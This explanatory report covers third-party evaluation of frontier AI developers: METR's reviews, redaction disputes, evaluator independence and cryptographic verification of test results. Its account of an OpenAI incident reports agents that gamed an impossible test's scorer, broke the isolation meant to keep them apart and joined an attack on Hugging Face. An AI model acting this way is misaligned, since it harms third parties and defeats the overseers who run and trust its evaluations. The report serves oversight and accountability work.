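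METR's reviews of the sabotage reports summarize Anthropic's argument and the redactions in the public version. Readers still can't see the redacted passages, but an outsider who has seen them describes them and judges the full argument. In the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, the reviewers thought Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, though some parts would have benefited from more analysis.

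METR separately reviewed Anthropic's section on the risks of AI automating research and development. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), its evidence included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark where non-public evidence had informed its conclusions. These marks are more useful than the number of missing passages, since a single missing sentence could contain the figure on which the whole argument depends. They help readers see which conclusions to treat with caution.

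A practical weakness of the arrangement is that the reviewer and the public may be reading different drafts. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public text to reflect changes METR had already taken into account, though perhaps in different words. It promised a further review if any other changes materially affected its opinion. A bank that relies on such a review should check that the review covers the version the bank has read.

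METR continued the practice in autumn 2026 with two reviews of sections of Anthropic's August report. Customers learn no more from them than the public does, but a small bank could hardly have got those two dozen answers by itself. The bank still has to trust METR, a reviewer that Anthropic chose to give access.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The METR reviews covered an argument that Anthropic had prepared for publication. An investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 was a harder test of redaction because it covered an embarrassing failure that the company was still trying to understand.

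In July, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit software weaknesses. Many of the tasks turned out to be impossible, and agents looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood, concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

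OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could examine. It and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions covered what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. They did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were effective.

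The investigators had free access to OpenAI's models, of which they used about $400,000 worth, and talked to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't run the model that was mainly responsible, and OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using it too. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data and wait for OpenAI to supply it.

This nearly left the investigators with an incomplete picture. On their first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search for agents that used the message board. The two sets overlapped and totaled about 1,300 transcripts.

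The investigators then checked whether the data was complete. They took 100 random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They estimated from this that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board during the attack week. Other evaluators could use the same check to test whether a company has handed over nearly everything, without searching the company's computers. It works only if they also have a second record, such as the message board, that the company did not select with the same search.

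### What OpenAI removed

OpenAI could redact anything non-public from the public report except the general scope and terms of the work. It used this right mostly to protect intellectual property. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public one. The investigators paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some figures, part of one agent's name, and some context on how it had trained and used the main model.

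At the top of the public report, the investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions." A public summary needs this kind of attestation. But it covers only the conclusions the investigators reached, and the agreed questions had already ruled out others. A bank that wants to know whether OpenAI's training encourages this behaviour would not find the answer even in the unredacted report. Readers probably lost more information to the limits on scope than to the redactions.

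METR needed good relations with AI companies and didn't want to discourage them from calling in outsiders after the next serious incident. The investigators write that these considerations affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stand by their findings and praise OpenAI for sharing so much.

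There is little reason to think they hid anything important, and a less honest team would not have mentioned the pressure. But emphasis matters in a summary, because a bank's security officer with twenty minutes to spare will read the first few pages and remember whatever comes first.

OpenAI also published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, in which it writes that the outside assessment informed its analysis. METR and Redwood did not see this report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their scope, though a hurried reader could take OpenAI's statement to mean that they had checked it.

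### The argument over what evaluators may publish

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that companies once required METR to submit certain evaluation reports for review and approval. METR considers the terms of its early 2026 pilot a meaningful improvement but warns that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability". Before approving the use of its non-public information, any company could withdraw without the public finding out. Companies could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

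In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence" days later. But as of October 5, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters. The companies reportedly worried that embedded staff might take secrets to rivals. By October 8, one of the sources said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

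Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with control their own methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. For new firms, it said it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports as they learn how its models operate. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

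Reuters' sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't check what either company asked for in private. But Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. This is narrower than a right to approve the whole report, but the difference could be small in practice, because almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is confidential. The difference depends on how broadly the contract defines "confidential" and whether the developer needs a reason to refuse.

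Anthropic's reply also means that two reports on the same company may not be equally independent. A bank reading a new evaluator's report on Anthropic should ask whether Anthropic approved the text. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

Evaluators also need employees to speak to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni writes that former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties. If so, evaluators could get less useful information from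 employees, even with full rights to publish.

Developers can set such terms partly because no law requires them to give evaluators access. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), supports third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves each company to decide when an assessment is appropriate.

### The researchers' open letter

Evaluators had set out their own terms before the dispute became public. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of September 18, more than 100 signatories asked for several protections. Reuters reported more than 200 signatories by October. Signatories included the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

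The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control, the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, and direct contact with its board. Companies should limit their confidentiality agreements and should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings. Evaluators also need funding that would continue after such findings.

The letter would let a company redact material only within a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, personal privacy, security or public safety. A company could not redact a finding just because it was embarrassing, or withhold a report by never finishing its review. But intellectual property is a broad category, and OpenAI used it to justify the limit of thirty quotations in the Hugging Face report, so the letter's conditions might not have changed that decision.

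Several signatories run evaluation organisations that would benefit from better access and secure funding, but the letter describes embedded evaluators only as a complement to greater public transparency and wider access for researchers. It therefore doesn't support a developer that wants to offer an evaluator's report in place of a system card.

### AEF-1

The letter's example of standard terms is AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's own standard and the source of the 20-day guideline. An evaluator that adopts it answers a checklist about its working conditions and conflicts of interest. METR, Transluce and SecureBio have used it.

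Customers can read a checklist like this without seeing any secrets. The bank can learn how much time the evaluators had and who paid them, even if the developer has removed half of the findings.

However, the checklist has gaps. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes a question about whether staff on an evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". An evaluator who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals commonly also ask about earlier ties, and PNAS counts those from the previous 48 months.

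Bak-Coleman cites a METR assessment of Anthropic in which one evaluator was discussing a job with the company while the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. He links to METR's own disclosures for this, so METR seems to have told readers more than the checklist question required, which another organization might not do.

AEF-1 also requires that the developer under evaluation "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Bak-Coleman notes that this does not expressly rule out control by a competitor. Goodfire, which will look inside OpenAI's models during training, took an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not forbid the work. No public evidence suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire or has learned anything through it. Training methods are among the secrets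 developers most want to keep from rivals, but OpenAI evidently decided it could manage the risk of exposing them.

Bak-Coleman calls the evaluations "captured", which goes further than his examples prove. The field is small, and people who know how to test frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them. Evaluators could easily disclose these ties by listing relevant jobs, consulting work and job offers from the past few years, without revealing any developer's secrets.

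### Apollo's terms with OpenAI

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on September 30, 2026, proposes that evaluators verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and report publicly on the results. Apollo's November agreement with OpenAI shows how much of this it could get in a negotiation.

Under the terms quoted by thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. By contrast, when METR and Redwood described a redaction in the Hugging Face investigation, they had to find wording that OpenAI would accept, and the statement at the top of the report was the fallback.

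The terms are stricter about what employees tell Apollo. Apollo can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For instance, a researcher might say in an interview that colleagues had ignored a warning from a monitoring system. If OpenAI declined to attest to this and Apollo found no record of the warning, Apollo could not include the claim in its public report. It could still say that OpenAI had declined an attestation and explain how this limited its conclusions.

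OpenAI has a reasonable argument for the rule, since an employee can be mistaken and a published rumour is hard to correct. But the rule gives OpenAI the most control over claims that have no written record, which interviews are best suited to uncover. If Apollo reports that OpenAI declined an attestation, the bank will at least know which subject to ask OpenAI about before it renews its contract.

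## Proving a test result without revealing the model or the test

The arrangements that evaluators and developers have negotiated for sensitive evidence all depend on someone seeing confidential material and keeping it secret. For test results, cryptography can instead let an evaluator test a model without receiving its weights or showing the developer the questions. A customer who has seen neither the weights nor the questions can then check that the score is genuine.

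### Hashes, enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a public formula computes from a file. One common formula, SHA-256, gives 64 characters whether the file is a one-line email or the weights of a large model. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to build a second file that matches it. A developer can therefore publish the hash of its weights without revealing them, and can't later pass off other weights as the same ones. The hash can't show how similar two models are, because an hour of extra training changes it as completely as replacing the whole model.

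A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how enclaves work. The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from it. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip also hashes the enclave's software as it loads and signs the hashes. Outsiders can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed to. If the owner has altered the software, the hashes won't match.

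The check provides little assurance if the agreed software is itself unsafe. For example, if the software allowed remote logins, an administrator could log in after the check and change it. The outsiders therefore need to read the source code, rebuild the program from it, and confirm that the result has the expected hash. They can share this work, because one honest person who gets a different hash is enough to expose a substitution.

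A zero-knowledge proof needs no special chip. The developer runs the model on a question and then produces a mathematical proof that the answer came from weights with the published fingerprint. To build the proof, software rewrites every step of the model's computation as equations, and even a toy language model needs more than nine million of them. The proof system combines the equations using random numbers that the developer can't choose, so a false step anywhere would almost certainly make the combined check fail. "Zero-knowledge" means the check reveals nothing else about the weights.

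The developer has to run the model on the test questions before it can prove anything about the answers. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) acknowledges that the proof in one such system can hide the weights from an auditor but does not hide the input from the developer. To keep a test private from the developer, an evaluator needs an enclave or much slower methods of computing on encrypted data.

### A test of 500 credit files

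Suppose an evaluator has written 500 fictional credit files, each with one past default, and wants to know how often a developer's model omits the default when summarizing a file. The steps below follow the design that Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built and tested at Cambridge (*Attestable Audits*, 2025).

1. The developer hashes the model's weights and publishes the fingerprint, which begins 7f3a.
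2. The evaluator hashes the 500 files and the program that will score the summaries. This fingerprint begins c91e.
3. One of them starts an enclave on a rented computer. The enclave creates an encryption key, and the chip signs a statement that ties the key to the software in the enclave. Both parties check the statement.
4. The developer encrypts the weights with that key and uploads them. The evaluator does the same with the files and the scoring program. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
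5. The enclave hashes what it has received, runs the model on the files and counts the omissions.
6. The chip signs a short result: model 7f3a left out the default in 15 of the 500 files in test c91e. The result goes into a public log and the enclave shuts down, which destroys the key to everything in its memory.

A bank can now look up the result and check the chip's signature. The bank then knows that a model with the fingerprint 7f3a missed 3% of the defaults, but not yet whether it is the model its loan officers use.

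To close that gap, the developer would also have to serve the model from an enclave. Before sending a credit file, the bank's software would request a signed statement of what the enclave was running, and would send the file only if the fingerprint was 7f3a. In the Cambridge design, each answer also comes with a signed record that links the model, the question, the answer and the test result. If a summary later turned out to be wrong, the bank could show a regulator which model had produced it.

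### Which model the customer gets

An ordinary AI service returns only text, so the bank has no fingerprint to compare. It could ask the developer for one, but a dishonest developer could send 7f3a. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions the risk that a provider shows auditors an unbiased model and gives its users a biased one. A more ordinary temptation is to switch to a cheaper version when the servers are busy.

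Some services already come close to what the bank needs. Microsoft's confidential inference service on Azure runs a language model in an enclave and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, reports that OpenAI is working with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon, to bring such protection to their services, but calls the gap between demonstrations and production systems substantial.

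Customers could also make spot checks. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a customer pick an answer it has already received and challenge the developer to prove that it came from the tested weights. The developer doesn't know in advance which answers the customer will pick. If it uses a different model for a fraction *f* of its answers, the chance that *k* random challenges catch at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. With 1% of answers from the wrong model, 100 challenges would catch at least one 63% of the time, and 300 would do so 95% of the time. Spot checks therefore work well against a developer that routinely uses a weaker model to save money, but they are unlikely to catch a switch that lasted a single afternoon.

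### Google's pilot with Singapore

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the first "double-blind" evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026). The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a lightweight model. AVERI, an audit research institute, tested it with reserve prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons that no model had ever processed. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute, a government body, ran a separate private test on harmful content in a Singaporean context.

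The Google pilot went well beyond a 2024 trial in which Anthropic and the British institute used the same software, PySyft, to run GPT-2 on five rows of a biology dataset. Both the model and the data in that trial were public, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, so neither side risked exposing secrets. In the Google pilot, the enclave held a proprietary model's weights and secret test questions.

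Each side may also want to hide its code. A developer's program for running its model can be a trade secret, but an evaluator can't safely upload its questions to an enclave that runs a program the evaluator hasn't read. Trask and colleagues propose blacking out the secret passages and having a tool confirm that those passages use only operations from an approved list. The list contains ordinary mathematics, such as adding two tables of numbers, and nothing that could send data out of the enclave.

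In the pilot, nobody outside Google could inspect or screen all of the code, because replacing the proprietary parts of Gemini's software would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation. Google's own services also signed and verified the statement about what the enclave was running, and outsiders can't reproduce the individual builds of its operating system. An enclave is supposed to protect its users unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude. Here the cloud provider was also the company under test, so the evaluators had to trust Google more than the word "double-blind" suggests. They probably still ran less risk than if they had sent their prompts through Google's ordinary API, where Google could have read them all.

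The pilot has shown that the method can work, but it has not produced evidence that customers can use. Trask and colleagues, who all work for organisations that took part, publish no scores and describe no way for a Gemini customer to check that it is getting the model AVERI tested.

### What enclaves cost

Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, in an Amazon enclave and sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave had no access to a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models. It produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) per second, compared with 202 on a GPU, which is about 110 times faster. The missing GPU was the main reason for the gap, since the enclave's type of processor produced only 2.04 tokens per second even without the enclave.

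They put the enclave's cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure matches the ordinary processor in their price list. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens against 12 cents. Either cost is affordable for a single test. If the 500 credit summaries were 200 tokens each, the enclave would take about 15 hours to write them and cost less than $6, not counting the time it needs to read the files.

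The researchers had to compress the model to fit it into memory, which lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%. Their system can prove that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. If a bank used the full model, its certificate would be valid only for the compressed version.

Newer chips remove most of these problems by extending the enclave to the GPU. Trask and colleagues give an overhead of under 5%, but they take this from a 2023 Nvidia article and did not measure it in the pilot. Other measurements vary a good deal:

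- On Nvidia's H100 chips, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that a model processed 4–8% less text in a given time.
- *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that users waited 21–30% longer, depending on the model.
- On the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of 1–3% with careful configuration and 30–40% with standard settings. They work for a company called Confidential.ai, which gives them a reason to stress the lower figure.

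Even a 40% loss would hardly matter for a test that runs overnight, but it would matter to a developer that had to serve every customer from an enclave. The bank can't compare fingerprints unless the developer does so. Large models also run on many GPUs, while the Google pilot used one. Trask and colleagues name using many GPUs as their next step, but they consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing overhead.

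### Proofs have become much cheaper

In 2024, South and colleagues proved the output of a language model with 250,000 parameters, thousands of times smaller than the Llama model in the Cambridge test. Each token the model wrote required a separate proof, which took 46 minutes to produce. Anyone could check a proof in under three seconds. The researchers concluded that the method was not yet usable for frontier models.

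Two years later, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved a 4,096-token run of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation and costs 6.4 cents. If each credit file and its summary came to 4,096 tokens, proofs for all 500 files would cost about $32 and take about 13 hours.

However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would be enough to expose a closed model. Anthropic, a leading developer, has built FlashProve, which does hide the weights. According to Solberg, who is comparing it with his own work, FlashProve can handle Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. The demonstration did not use Anthropic's own model, Claude. In batches of 24, FlashProve averages about nine seconds per 1,024-token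 request, but by default each proof covers only the next token.

| Prototype | Method | Model | Reported cost | Hides the weights? | Hides the test from the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | Zero-knowledge proof | 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes per token | Yes | No |
| Schnabl and colleagues, 2025 | Enclave without GPU | 8 billion parameters, compressed | About 110 times slower than a GPU | Yes | Yes |
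| Trask and colleagues, 2026 | Enclave with GPU | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Under 5% extra, not measured | Yes | Yes |
| Solberg, 2026 | Proof, not zero-knowledge | 32 billion parameters | 41 to 50 times the computing time | No | No |
| FlashProve, 2026, as Solberg describes it | Zero-knowledge proof | 400 billion parameters | About 9 seconds per request, in batches | Yes | No |

A less obvious drawback of exact proofs is that they require changing the model's arithmetic. AI models normally use arithmetic whose rounding varies slightly between runs, but a proof needs a calculation that always gives the same result. Solberg therefore converts the model to whole-number arithmetic. The converted model's preferred next token matches the original's 86.3% of the time. Converting two related models changed their scores on standard tests by no more than two points, so the damage seems modest. However,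 the proof would apply to the model the bank uses only if the developer served the converted version.

Checking only part of the computation requires less computation than proving all of it. In the method of Anchuri and colleagues, the developer commits to every intermediate value, and a verifier then checks a few random paths from the model's output back to its input. This takes milliseconds and should detect a substantially different model, but it could miss a subtle change, and it also reveals some information about the weights.

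### A genuine score for the wrong test

A chip will sign a test result whether or not the test is good. If all 500 fictional files mention the default on the first page, for example, a model could score perfectly and still miss defaults that appear only in the notes of a real file. South and colleagues concede that a verifiable result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". If the test is private, the bank can't check for such flaws unless the evaluator releases some retired questions.

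Some grading also takes human judgement. In the Google pilot, AVERI's staff decided which of the model's answers were harmful. A signature can prove which answers they read, but not that they judged them sensibly.

A developer can also mislead customers with genuine scores. Trask and colleagues cite a frontier developer that tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and then published the best result. A developer using an enclave could do the same, and the published result would still have a valid signature. To prevent this, the parties could agree to log every test when it starts, so that customers could see that the other 26 results were missing.

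### When the chip fails

Researchers have broken into enclaves using methods such as studying patterns in the encrypted memory, interrupting the processor at chosen moments, and redirecting its memory accesses. Manufacturers can fix many of these flaws, and customers can refuse statements from chips with outdated software. But if a chip's secret key leaked, a thief could use it to sign any result.

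Schnabl and colleagues suggest running a test on several manufacturers' hardware, which makes the result harder to forge but the model's weights easier to steal. If each of three kinds of enclave independently has a 1% chance of being broken, a forger, who would have to break all three, has a chance of 0.01³, or one in a million. A thief would need to break only one, and the chance of that rises from 1% with a single enclave to 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, with three. A bank might well prefer three enclaves, but a developer with billions of dollars invested in its weights would probably prefer one, in its own data centre.

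### Updates and people

Because developers keep updating their models, Brundage and colleagues want an audit's findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them are no longer true. A fingerprint works well for changes to the weights, because the bank's software would detect the new hash the first time it connected after an update.

The fingerprint covers only the parts of the service that were hashed. If the developer rewrote the model's standing instructions or removed a filter, the hash of the weights would still be 7f3a, but the summaries might get worse. The developer could include those parts in the fingerprint, as Azure's policy does in part, but then every harmless correction would invalidate the score. The best solution is probably to repeat the test automatically after each change, which is realistic when a run costs a few dollars and the legal agreements are already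 in place.

An enclave cannot compute whether a manager ignored a warning or whether employees feel free to raise one. Hashing can help a little with documents. If a developer published the hash of its release policy in March, it could not rewrite the policy in June and claim that nothing had changed. But someone would still have to interview the staff to learn whether they followed the policy. Brundage and colleagues leave governance and safety culture to periodic assessments of that kind.

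### What the bank could do with it

The bank could take the evaluator's place and upload its own credit files. The developer would never see the files or be able to train on them, so the bank could use last month's files and reuse the same test on the next model. The bank's lawyers would have to approve putting real customers' data in the enclave, but they face much the same question whenever the bank uses the service.

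The result would also be easy to share. A signed score contains no secrets, so a developer has little reason to require an NDA for it. The bank could show it to its insurer, its clients or a journalist, and each could check the signature without trusting the bank. Checking currently takes some expertise, but Trask and colleagues hope it will eventually be as simple as looking for the padlock in a web browser.

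However, much of what developers keep from customers is not a test result. The bank can't use an enclave to learn how well the developer guards its weights, which weaknesses it has yet to repair, or whether its training rewarded cheating. At most, the enclave could produce the AI summaries of sensitive material that Brundage and colleagues suggest. The signature would then prove which program processed the training records, but not that the developer had uploaded all of them.
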